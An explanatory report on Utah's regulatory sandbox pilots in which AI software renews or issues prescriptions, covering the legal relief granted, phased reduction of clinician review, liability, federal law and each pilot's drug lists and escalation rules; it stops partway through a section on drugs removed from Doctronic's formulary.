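# Removing Human Oversight from Clinical AI: Criteria and Monitoring in Regulatory Sandboxes

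## Clinical AI, prescription renewals and regulatory sandboxes

Clinical AI is software used to diagnose or treat patients. Most of it advises a clinician, who then decides. Since late 2025, however, the US state of Utah has let a handful of companies test AI systems that renew prescriptions themselves, and in one case write new ones. Licensed clinicians check every decision at first, then fewer decisions later if the results allow it. Strictly speaking, state and federal laws do not let an AI program handle prescriptions. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Utah officials waived those requirements and that the Food and Drug Administration, the federal regulator of medicines and medical devices, signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

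### One renewal, handled two ways

Most of the Utah tests concern renewals. A renewal is a new authorisation of a medicine the patient already takes, with no change of drug or dose. (Utah officials often call this a refill, a word pharmacists usually keep for a further supply under a prescription that is still valid.)

A patient who has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure medicine, for years may go to the pharmacy for more and find that the prescription has expired. The pharmacist contacts the prescriber's office, where the request waits until a clinician decides whether the patient should stay on the drug. If the clinician approves, the office sends a new prescription and the pharmacist dispenses the tablets.

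People disagree about how much thought goes into approving a renewal. Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant, says clinicians often renew without contacting the patient or by working through a standard set of questions. It makes this claim in the proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed despite the word "draft" in its title. Doctronic has an obvious interest in describing the step as routine. According to FOX 13, the Utah Medical Licensing Board pointed to side effects, drug interactions, reasons a particular patient should not take a drug, and the need to judge whether the treatment is still right. Both accounts could be accurate, because a clinician may approve nearly every lisinopril request with little deliberation and still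 catch the rare patient who should stop taking it.

Under the Doctronic agreement, the same patient opens a web application instead. A notice discloses that the service is generative AI. The patient creates an account, proves their identity through an outside verification company, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the name, drug and dose from the picture. It then checks Surescripts, a US electronic prescription network, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

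The software then asks what the lisinopril is for and whether it is working. It also asks whether the patient has noticed side effects, developed an allergy, started another medicine or supplement, fallen ill, or missed the laboratory tests that people on this drug should have. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If the renewal fits the guidelines, the software sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case falls outside them or raises a safety concern, the software escalates it to a human clinician. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point.

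The pharmacist can see that an AI system generated the prescription and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. A licensed physician's name still appears on it. But once doctors stop checking beforehand, a clinician no longer approves or rejects each patient's request. The patient's usual clinic isn't involved either, since the physicians who take escalated cases work with Doctronic. Much of the medical information then comes from what the patient reports.

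The prices may explain why a company would want to get to that point. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a physician, according to its proposal. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. That seems too low to keep paying a physician to read every case carefully.

### Advice and action

Many hospitals already use AI that advises clinicians. FOX 13 reported an example from Jim Hotaling, a surgeon and the chief innovation officer at University of Utah Health. An AI tool went through a young patient's long medical record and flagged that three male relatives had suffered sudden cardiac death before age 40. Hotaling spoke to the patient and confirmed the history, and the patient was treated for a potentially lethal heart rhythm problem. If the tool had been wrong, the conversation would probably have exposed the mistake.

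The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for US state lawmakers to adopt, draws the same distinction in its *Clinical AI Services Act*. The bill exempts software that gives information or advice to a licensed provider, as long as the provider keeps independent authority and responsibility for both the decision and carrying it out. The exemption does not cover software whose output takes effect without that provider, as in the lisinopril case, where the output is itself the order to the pharmacist.

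Doctronic's system is in effect an adviser as long as a physician must approve each renewal before it is issued. When that approval stops, the same system becomes an autonomous prescriber, even if its code hasn't changed. The rules for reducing review are therefore very important.

### How review shrinks

Utah's prescribing agreements use three levels of review, which differ in how they would handle an error. For example, the software might renew lisinopril for a patient who has become pregnant, even though pregnancy is a reason to stop the drug.

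Under prior review, a clinician checks the AI's decision before it takes effect and can block a mistaken renewal before the patient receives the tablets. Under retrospective review, a clinician still checks every decision, but only after it has taken effect. The clinician can spot the mistake and call the patient, who may have been taking the drug for days. Under sampled review, a clinician checks only a fraction of decisions, again after they have taken effect. If the sample is one in ten, there is a 90% chance that no reviewer sees the patient's case, and her safety depends on the software's own screening, the pharmacist, or her raising the problem herself.

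Each prescribing pilot begins with prior review and moves to the lighter levels in order as it meets conditions such as a minimum number of cases or a minimum rate of agreement between the AI and the reviewing doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that pilots leave the supervised position "on evidence, not on schedule".

So far the later steps are mainly plans. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the pilot was still in its first phase about three months after launch, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request. By October 2026 no Utah pilot was publicly known to have moved beyond full prior review. Officials had received no report of a serious safety incident in Doctronic's first three months, but a physician had to approve each request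 before it went to the pharmacy. The early safety record therefore covers the AI and the doctor working together, and can't show what would have happened without the doctor.

### What a regulatory sandbox is

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator relaxes named rules for a named product, for a limited time and on stated conditions, to gather evidence. The term comes from software, where a sandbox is a closed-off environment for running untested code. Regulatory sandboxes developed in finance, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known early example in 2016 so that firms could try new services on real customers under supervision. Energy and transport regulators later adopted the idea.

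Health regulators have used it more cautiously. Jasper Tromp, a physician and researcher at the National University of Singapore, compared three sandboxes that covered digital health:

- Singapore's health ministry ran one for telemedicine and mobile medicine from 2018 to 2021.
- England's Care Quality Commission, which inspects health providers, ran one in 2019 and 2020 that took in digital triage and AI diagnostics.
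- The UK Information Commissioner's Office has run one on the use of personal data since 2018.

Tromp reports in *Designing and Governing Digital Health Regulatory Sandboxes* that none of the three sandboxes waived a rule. Companies joined for clarity, access to the regulator and a chance to influence later rules. Tromp concludes that full compliance is the norm in healthcare, even during experiments. Utah's sandbox departs from that norm by waiving the rule that would otherwise stop the product.

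Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office), which runs the sandbox, in 2024. To grant relief, the Office must sign a contract called a regulatory mitigation agreement with the company and the agency that regulates the profession concerned. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing (the Division), which licenses clinicians and agrees not to enforce named rules during the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out eight steps to an agreement, including a detailed proposal that outside clinical and technical reviewers assess and a demonstration version that officials can try to break. Arizona and Texas have also created AI sandboxes, and Wyoming was preparing one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for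 AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

### Why not simply change the law?

The Office says nobody yet knows what the new law should contain. Legislators wrote most of Utah's rules before this technology existed, so a rule may block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm it was meant to prevent, or because the product does risk that harm. A trial is supposed to help distinguish these cases, and the Office presents the twelve-month term as a way to collect data before the state makes permanent changes.

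A sandbox is also easier to undo than a statute. A statute allowing AI prescribing would apply to every company that met its terms, and repealing it would take another act of the legislature. A mitigation agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks. The Office can end it at any time and for any reason, and the old rule then applies again. The initial term cannot exceed twelve months, but it can be extended.

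The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) argues that running a different workflow under supervision also lets the state see which steps in an ordinary renewal protect patients and which only add delay. This is plausible, but someone would also have to measure how often clinics get renewals wrong. Without that comparison, the pilot can show that the AI's route is faster, but not that the steps it skipped were useless.

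Waiting can also harm patients. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and a patient who cannot get a renewal may go without the medicine. Zachary Boyd, the Office's director, warned in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Utah works to keep AI from getting 'stuck' in regulation* (2026) that regulators are in real danger of getting stuck.

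The main objection is that a sandbox gathers its evidence on real patients. The Medical Licensing Board warned that Doctronic's AI would authorise renewals without adequate clinical oversight, and board members complained that the state had not consulted them before the pilot began. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that the Division and the Office declined to suspend the pilot. In its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) promised to involve the board more in vetting and oversight. The board now has a working group that advises on proposals.

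The Office's mandate poses a less visible difficulty. The purposes listed in Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program* (2024), in the version that applied until May 2026, include researching the risks of AI and evaluating regulation, but also encouraging the development of AI in the state. The same officials therefore promote the industry and judge its products. Tromp notes that close collaboration between regulator and firm helps both to learn but needs safeguards against regulatory capture, the tendency of a regulator to adopt the outlook of the firms it oversees. The press release announcing Doctronic gave some grounds for this worry, since it described an effort that "aims to demonstrate" that safe, well-regulated AI can improve patients' use of their medicines, when a test should also be able to show the opposite.

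### Utah's five pilots

The state had worked with health companies in the sandbox before, including ElizaChat and Dentacor. The five pilots below are the ones in which AI takes on treatment decisions while human review is reduced in phases. None of the formularies (the lists of medicines the AI may handle) includes controlled substances, which are drugs under special legal restrictions because of their potential for abuse.

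- Doctronic renews common medicines for conditions ranging from asthma to high blood pressure. The parties signed on 23 and 24 October 2025, and the service went live that December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. Its first term ran to October 2026, and any continuation requires a decision by the Office.
- Legion Health renews maintenance psychiatric medicines, such as the antidepressants known as SSRIs. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* dates the agreement to mid-March 2026.
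- August AI, which the state announced on 5 October 2026, is to renew long-term medicines for adults in stable condition.
- Nolla Health issues first prescriptions as well as renewals, for mild to moderate acne. Its software scores photographs of the patient's face and chooses among eight creams, gels and other topical medicines. It began serving patients on 5 October 2026, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported.
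- Expect Fitness, also part of the October announcement, is to draft pelvic-floor exercise plans for women with conditions such as incontinence, pelvic pain and problems after childbirth. Its platform assigns a diagnosis code from a questionnaire and builds the plan from that. Physical therapists review the plans in the first phase.

The Office puts Nolla Health and Expect Fitness in a separate category, "care pathway" pilots, because their software assesses a new complaint and recommends a treatment. In a renewal, a clinician has already considered at least once whether the patient should have the drug. Nolla's AI has no such earlier decision to rely on, though an acne cream can do far less harm than many of the medicines on Doctronic's list. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, Boyd describes acne as common and comparatively low-risk.

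Regulators face the same three questions for creams and blood-pressure tablets, though the answers may differ. When may doctors stop checking every AI decision? What evidence would justify this, given that doctors were still checking while the state collected it? And once most decisions go out without a doctor's review, how would anyone find out that a patient had been harmed?

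## How a sandbox lifts the requirement for a licensed prescriber

Utah's law against practising medicine without a licence still covers AI prescribing, and the state has not licensed any AI system. Instead, the Division has promised in writing not to enforce that law against particular companies for particular tasks. The promise binds only that state agency, so courts, federal regulators and injured patients keep whatever powers they had before. Most of the legal doubts about the pilots arise from this limit.

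### From application to signature

The Office's power comes from SB 149, a 2024 bill that created what is now the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024). A company that wants relief must show the Office that:

- it has the technical expertise to run the AI responsibly
- it has enough money to meet its obligations during the test
- the technology offers potential substantial benefits to consumers, which may outweigh the risks of relaxing the rules
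- it has an effective plan to monitor and minimise those risks
- the scale, scope and length of the test suit the risks.

A company can meet all of these requirements without proving that its product works. A sandbox exists partly to allow this, but Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. The main study in Doctronic's proposal covered urgent-care consultations, not renewals.

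Mark Steinagel, the Division's director, signed the Doctronic agreement alongside the Office. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) only advises the Division, so its call to suspend the pilot did not bind the state.

The 2024 statute was not obviously written with an AI prescriber in mind. It defined relief to include terms on when a company might owe users restitution, how long it would have to correct a breach, and how far the state would reduce civil fines. A catch-all also allowed "other terms" tailored to the technology. Utah's December 2024 agreement with ElizaChat, which makes a mental wellness app for teenagers, fits the listed terms well. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* reports that the company got 30 days to correct the problem if the app strayed into conversations that require a therapist's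 licence. Doctronic got much more relief, presumably under the catch-all, because the Division agreed not to penalise the unlicensed activity at all.

The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since 6 May 2026, later made the power explicit by allowing an agreement to permit a company to use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere" with that use. It also deleted a sentence that required the Office to work with participants to set benchmarks and assess outcomes. The Office must still audit participants regularly and report its findings to the legislature each year.

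### What the Division agreed not to enforce

The relief itself is in Schedule A of the agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the Division signed with Doctronic. It begins with a permission: Doctronic may use its AI to authorise the renewal of a Utah resident's verified prescription to a pharmacist licensed in Utah. The Division then makes these promises:

- It will take no action against Doctronic for "unlawful conduct", the legal category that includes practising a licensed profession without a licence.
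- It will not enforce the state's telehealth rules, provided the AI meets a modified set of a telehealth provider's duties.
- It will not act against clinicians who work for Doctronic merely because their names appear as prescriber on the AI's renewals.

The modifications to the telehealth duties matter because they change what history the software must take and what records it must keep. Utah normally expects a telehealth provider to obtain and document a patient's history before prescribing, and bars prescribing on the basis of a questionnaire or a patient-generated history alone. Doctronic's software counts as complying if it follows the workflow in the company's proposal, which includes a label photograph, a Surescripts check and questions. The modified rules also don't require the software to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic promised in its proposal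 to log every decision point for later review, but a log for reviewers doesn't guarantee the patient access to a record.

Doctronic's general health chatbot and video visits get no relief, and the relief for renewals depends on Doctronic keeping to the terms. If the company breaks the terms, the Office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the agreement becomes void and the Division can resume normal enforcement.

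### Twelve months, and then

Doctronic's one-year term started when the contract was signed, so the company spent part of it preparing for its first patient. The contract allowed a single extension of up to 12 months, which the company had to request at least 30 days before the term ended. The 2026 amendments raised the statutory maximum to two extensions, so a pilot can now last up to three years.

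The state's rule on extensions, in the Utah Administrative Code's *Regulatory Mitigation* as it stood in January 2025, lets the Office consider how useful the company's participation has been, how much more the state could learn, and whether new AI laws are coming. The Office can consider patient safety only as "any other relevant factor". It can refuse an extension for any lawful reason.

Either Doctronic or the Office can end the agreement at will, and the relief stops when notice arrives. A company has no property right to stay in the sandbox. The state can therefore end the relief much faster than it can revoke a doctor's licence, which generally requires a formal process. The termination clause does not let the Division end the agreement at will, even though the agreement suspends the Division's enforcement.

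### What stays in force

Every law that the agreement does not expressly waive still applies, and patients can sue. The agreement also preserves the legal remedies of the state and its political subdivisions, except the Division's, so its text appears to let other Utah authorities act against Doctronic. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion Health's agreement likewise waives certain Division enforcement but no liability to an injured patient.

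Privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws also remain in place. Doctronic accepted some stricter duties than it would otherwise have had. It must protect data under a policy written for government bodies, and it may not sell users' information or use it for advertising, even after removing their identities.

A state cannot waive federal law, and this agreement does not purport to. It leaves Doctronic to obtain any federal permissions it needs.

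### The name on the prescription

Every prescription in the pilots is issued under the licence and national provider number of a physician, the prescriber of record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relies heavily on this in its answers to the public. It says that every order has an accountable practitioner and that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched".

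That is hard to reconcile with Schedule A, in which the Division agreed not to enforce the provisions on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against certain named prescribers. The agreement covers a prescriber who relied on the AI and did nothing more than be named, and who did not interact directly with the patient or another health care provider. The standards remain law, but the Division has agreed not to enforce them where the physician did the least.

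Such a clause is sensible because it would be unfair to discipline a doctor for taking part in an arrangement that the state approved, and a doctor who treats the patient should answer for the treatment. But it also gives physicians a reason to avoid involvement. A physician who phones a patient about a doubtful renewal appears to lose the protection, while one who never looks at the case keeps it. The clause will matter once prior review ends, but until then it probably matters little, because a physician who reads and approves a renewal has done more than participate in name.

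The Office also gives a second account of the physician's role, in which a physician approves each refill "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set" for the AI. A familiar example of approval by protocol is the standing order, which lets a nurse give a flu vaccine without asking a doctor about each patient. But a licensed nurse still sees each patient in person.

### Who would answer for a harmful renewal

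Suppose that prior review has ended and the software renews lisinopril for a patient without discovering that she is pregnant. The possible defendants stand in quite different positions:

- Doctronic accepted full responsibility in the contract for monitoring and operating the service, and the patient can sue it.
- The named physician could face a malpractice suit but, under Schedule A, not discipline by the Division. The physician might also argue that no doctor-patient relationship ever existed.
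- The pharmacist gets no relief from Schedule A and keeps the usual professional duties.
- The state disclaims responsibility by statute, and Doctronic agreed to hold the Office and the Division harmless against claims arising from its work.

So the patient has someone to sue, but it is less clear whether she would win. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because no one has brought the question to them.

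Part of the difficulty is the learned intermediary doctrine. Under this rule, a drug manufacturer that adequately warns the prescribing doctor has generally met its duty to warn, and the doctor is expected to inform the patient. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, explain that an AI developer may be able to use the same defense when its software advises a clinician. The defense is not available when the software advises a patient directly, and it is unsettled whether product liability, negligence or some other theory would then apply. They set aside Utah's renewals as a separate case with its own licensing questions. On their reasoning, Doctronic could point to a real intermediary during prior review. Afterwards it could point only to a physician who had not seen the case, and a court might well decide that this physician does not count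 as an intermediary.

Doctronic's terms of service add to the uncertainty. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports Mello's finding that they disclaim liability for harm caused by the company's products. The Office now says that it contractually prohibits participants from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. The agreement Doctronic signed in October 2025 contains no such clause, but it lets the Office prescribe further safeguards, so the Office may have imposed the ban later. A court might not enforce a disclaimer anyway. Etkin and Joralemon cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal district court decided in 2025 that a chatbot can be a product for design-defect claims, despite the company's terms of service. The case settled before an appeals court could review it.

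A patient would also need evidence of the software's questions, her answers and its reason for approving the renewal. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned the Office that patients may struggle to get such records, and asked that every AI-assisted encounter be documented in a form investigators can use. The exemption from the telehealth record-keeping duty makes the concern about access to records reasonable.

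### Insurance

The Office says that before enrolling any patients, participants must either carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI-related risks or self-insure. The October 2025 agreement has no insurance clause, but Doctronic bought a policy anyway. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the policy holds the AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician.

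Insurance helps a company pay injured patients, which a start-up might otherwise be unable to do. It does not determine whether the company owes anything, because a liability insurer ordinarily pays only when the company is liable or chooses to settle. A patient's protection also depends on the policy's limits and exclusions. Self-insurance protects patients even less, because the company pays from its own funds, which may run out before a lawsuit ends.

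### The federal question

Even if Utah's agreement is sound, two federal legal questions remain. Sara Gerke, a law professor who co-wrote a *New England Journal of Medicine* article on the pilot, described them to the University of Illinois news bureau. The first is whether the software is a medical device. If it is, it would typically need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before reaching the market, even for a pilot. The second is whether federal law allows an AI to authorise a prescription.

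On whether the software is a medical device, the state and Doctronic argue that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate through licensing. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, replies that this use meets the definition of a device in the FDA's guidance. Congress has exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, and many companies design their products to stay inside the exemption. But Etkin and Joralemon note that the FDA's January 2026 guidance on such software assumes a supervised clinical workflow. The argument that the software merely supports a clinician would therefore weaken as Utah reduced human review.

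Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a refill needs the authorisation of the prescriber, defined as a "practitioner licensed by law". Gerke reads this as probably requiring a human clinician in the decision. If a pharmacist dispenses a prescription drug without valid authorisation, the law treats the drug as "misbranded", even if its label is accurate. According to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*, misbranding can bring civil or criminal penalties.

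Utah's best argument is probably that the prescriber of record authorises the renewals. If a physician can authorise renewals in advance through a protocol, a licensed practitioner has arguably authorised each one. But naming a physician and adopting a protocol would not be enough if the law requires a decision about the individual patient. Prior review largely avoids this problem, but the first pilot to leave that phase would face it directly.

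The FDA has given little guidance. In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review relayed a Politico report that the agency had declined to comment and said the matter was outside its regulatory remit. In July, an FDA spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots but was committed to encouraging medical innovation. Doctronic's executives would not tell the newspaper whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA's own experiment, the TEMPO pilot, relaxes enforcement for some digital health devices while their makers collect data.

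None of this is a ruling that the pilots are lawful. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told Politico that the agency might defer to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or might later act to bring the technology into compliance. The Office says its agreements affect only state professional rules and do not interfere with the FDA. That is correct, but it doesn't establish whether Doctronic complies with federal law.

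Congress could settle part of this by passing the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a House bill that would let an AI system qualify as a prescribing practitioner if state law authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. Bressman reported in April 2026 that the bill had not left committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Even if it became law, an AI system in Utah would need FDA approval, clearance or authorisation as well as the state's permission. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many of them based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank. These bills could replace temporary relief with permanent state permission, but they could not change the federal definition of a prescriber.

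### Sandboxes elsewhere

Texas has the closest equivalent. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, lets approved companies test AI for up to 36 months without a licence the state would otherwise require. The state's Department of Information Resources runs the programme, and any agency that regulates the activity must also approve. Utah now also allows up to 36 months, but the Office must decide each year whether to continue.

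The other states are harder to compare. The Philadelphia Inquirer lists Wyoming and Texas as states that are waiving rules for AI. Arizona also has a sandbox, and Doctronic's founders have held talks with officials there and in Texas. In 2025, Delaware's lawmakers directed a state commission to design a sandbox for agentic AI, which is software that carries out tasks with some independence. Relief in one state does not apply in another. The Quarles law firm's note *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* raises the question of whether a pharmacy elsewhere could treat a Utah AI renewal as valid. Schedule A does not settle this, because it covers only Utah residents and pharmacists licensed in Utah.

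The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is exempt from administrative fines under the Act but, as in Utah, remains liable for damage to others. The Act does not lift national rules on who may prescribe, so an EU sandbox could not by itself authorise what Doctronic does in Utah.

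The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk AI, a category that includes many AI medical devices. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny), override its output and stop it. For medical devices, the Act does not require a clinician to approve each decision, so sampled review might satisfy the oversight requirement. As adopted, the Act required national sandboxes by August 2026 and applied the oversight duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the medical-device duties to August 2028 at the latest.

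## Which decisions the AI may make, and when it must hand over to a human

Doctronic's relief covers only the renewals that its proposal describes, so the proposal also limits what the software may decide. The software can either continue a drug at the same dose or pass the case to a human. A doctor reading the same request could also lower the dose, order a blood test or switch the patient to another medicine.

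### One request, step by step

The lisinopril patient first confirms that she is in Utah and submits a selfie and photo ID, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Without this check, someone could obtain another person's medicine or open several accounts to stockpile tablets. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the company to use a verification service that meets IAL2, a federal identity-proofing standard.

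Next she photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks that the name on it matches hers. This should stop her from getting a drug that nobody prescribed to her. If the software can't read the label or match the name, it tells her it can't help and gives her an email address for technical support. It doesn't automatically send her to a physician, even though she may be about to run out of tablets.

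A genuine label can also be out of date. The Surescripts query should catch this if a doctor has since prescribed a different dose, but it is less useful if the doctor told her to stop taking the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) warns that a drug stopped at a recent visit may still look active in Surescripts, which mainly records what pharmacies have dispensed. Those records are also not a reliable source of laboratory results, blood-pressure readings or new diagnoses such as kidney disease.

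The eight-part medical assessment, which covers the drug and the patient's current health, has to fill these gaps. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company also runs prescriptions through a database to look for drug interactions.

Most of the rest depends on what the patient knows and chooses to report. For example, lisinopril often causes a dry cough, but a patient who thinks she has a cold may mention it only if the software asks about coughing. She may also correctly report having had her blood test without knowing that it showed a kidney problem. The proposal requires the software to ask whether she completed the tests, but not to obtain the results. The software also cannot measure her blood pressure. The pharmacist can (Drug Topics, 2026), but the agreement does not require this.

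The software must hand a case over to a human if it falls outside the clinical guidelines, if the information conflicts, if the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug, or if the case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow. The proposal doesn't give those thresholds, so an outsider can't tell how much complexity the software may handle alone. Once prior review ends, the pharmacist will be the last person who can stop a bad renewal before the patient takes the tablets.

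The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says companies must treat escalation as a sign that the tool is working. It also says they gain nothing by escalating less, but this is doubtful because companies presumably pay for the physician consultations that the Office says patients can have for free.

The workflow also relies on patients being honest. Critics quoted by Axios feared that people with an addiction could manipulate the system, although the ban on controlled substances removes the most obvious targets. Outside testers found weaknesses under adversarial use, but they tested Doctronic's public chatbot, which lacks some of the pilot's safeguards, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy judged that those safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely.

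### Limits that stand in for a doctor

A doctor who reviews every case can refuse the dangerous ones individually. Scope limits rule out whole categories in advance, and they still apply when doctors stop reviewing each case. The formulary mostly limits how much harm a mistake can do, rather than how often the software makes one. The ban on new drugs and dose changes restricts the software to treatments that a clinician previously chose.

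The cap on renewals limits how long a mistake can last. Once patients reach it, they must see a clinician in person or by telehealth before getting more. The Utah Department of Commerce's letter to the medical board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), describes these visits as happening at "regular intervals", but neither the letter nor the agreement gives a number for the cap. The proposal says only that the cap will vary by medicine, following the accepted standard of care.

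The number of renewals the cap allows matters because ordinary care already permits long gaps between clinician assessments. For many years, Utah has allowed refills of a non-controlled prescription for up to a year from the issue date, according to the Utah Board of Pharmacy's *August 2026 Utah State Newsletter* (2026). A patient could use up a year's refills without seeing a clinician and then turn to Doctronic. If the cap allowed four 90-day renewals, she would go nearly two years without a clinician reassessing her treatment.

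### How the four prescribing pilots compare

The later pilots have tighter limits on who can take part. Legion Health's is open only to stable patients, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*. Doctronic's agreement, by contrast, does not explicitly require patients to be adults or in stable condition, though the assessment should pick up some who are unstable.

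| Pilot | What the AI may prescribe | Patients | Main exclusions and reasons to escalate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals from a list of about 190 drugs, including blood thinners | Utah residents with a verified prescription | Controlled substances; complex cases, conflicting information, signs of a complication | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
| Legion Health | Renewals from a short psychiatric list | Stable patients | Antipsychotics and benzodiazepines; hard stops for suicidality, mania, pregnancy and severe side effects | Utah Department of Commerce |
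| August AI | Renewals from a list of about 148 drugs, lower-risk ones first | Stable adults | Controlled substances; screening for interactions and suicidality | FOX 13, Holland & Knight |
| Nolla Health | First prescriptions and renewals of topical acne medicines | Adults with mild to moderate acne | All oral acne drugs; severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding and organ impairment | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |

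The Office says it is less willing to test a use of AI when a wrong answer would do more harm, or harm that is harder to undo. Nolla's pilot fits that rule quite well. Its software chooses a patient's first treatment but can't prescribe isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

Doctronic's list fits the rule less well. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Pavelle called it "very conservative" and said the company plans to add medicines once it has shown that doing so is safe. The vitamins and antihistamines in Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* fit that description, but the list also includes five blood thinners: apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel, ticagrelor and aspirin. A patient on apixaban can bleed dangerously, and one who runs out of it can have a stroke, so a wrong refusal can do as much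 damage as a wrong approval. The list also includes cough and cold medicines, although the state told the medical board that the AI renews only prescriptions for specific chronic conditions.

In its May 2026 memorandum the Office proposed extra checks for some of the riskier drugs:

- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel.** The software would ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, new painkillers such as aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, a physician would see the patient at about day 90 and review the case twice a year after that, and current laboratory results would have to be on file.
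- **Prednisone and methylprednisolone.** The software could never renew a short course of these steroids on its own. A patient on long-term prednisone would see a physician at day 60 and then every three months.
- **Chlorthalidone.** This blood-pressure drug can disturb the body's salts, so the patient would need a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a physician visit at day 90.

Under these rules, the AI would mostly cover the gaps between appointments for such patients. The proposal leaves out ticagrelor, which carries a similar bleeding risk. It is also unclear whether the checks are in force. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, mentions a clarified process for "certain drugs", but the Office's public answer on changes to the contract doesn't mention the checks.

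The same drug can also have different safeguards in different pilots. TechRepublic names 13 medicines on Legion's list, and 11 of them are also on Doctronic's. A patient taking the antidepressant sertraline could therefore use either service if both accepted her. Legion's agreement requires escalation for any sign of suicidality or mania. Doctronic's agreement mentions neither and relies on its general triggers. Doctronic's software may well ask about both, but the agreement doesn't explicitly require it. Antidepressants can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder, and the Office's memorandum lists a new bipolar diagnosis among the facts that may be missing from a pharmacy record.

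How well a hard stop protects patients also depends on how quickly a human responds. The state says danger signs in Legion's pilot trigger immediate review by a clinician, but TechRepublic reports that urgent cases are supposed to reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. On that wording, a patient who reports suicidal thoughts on a Friday evening might wait until the following week.

### Why butalbital and flecainide came off the list

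By October 2026 the Office had removed two drugs from Doctronic's formulary. Flecainide corrects abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones, particularly in people with damaged hearts. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about it, and the May memorandum recommended removing it along with any similar drugs. Several Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists had reviewed the formulary before launch and had some higher-risk drugs removed, but not flecainide.

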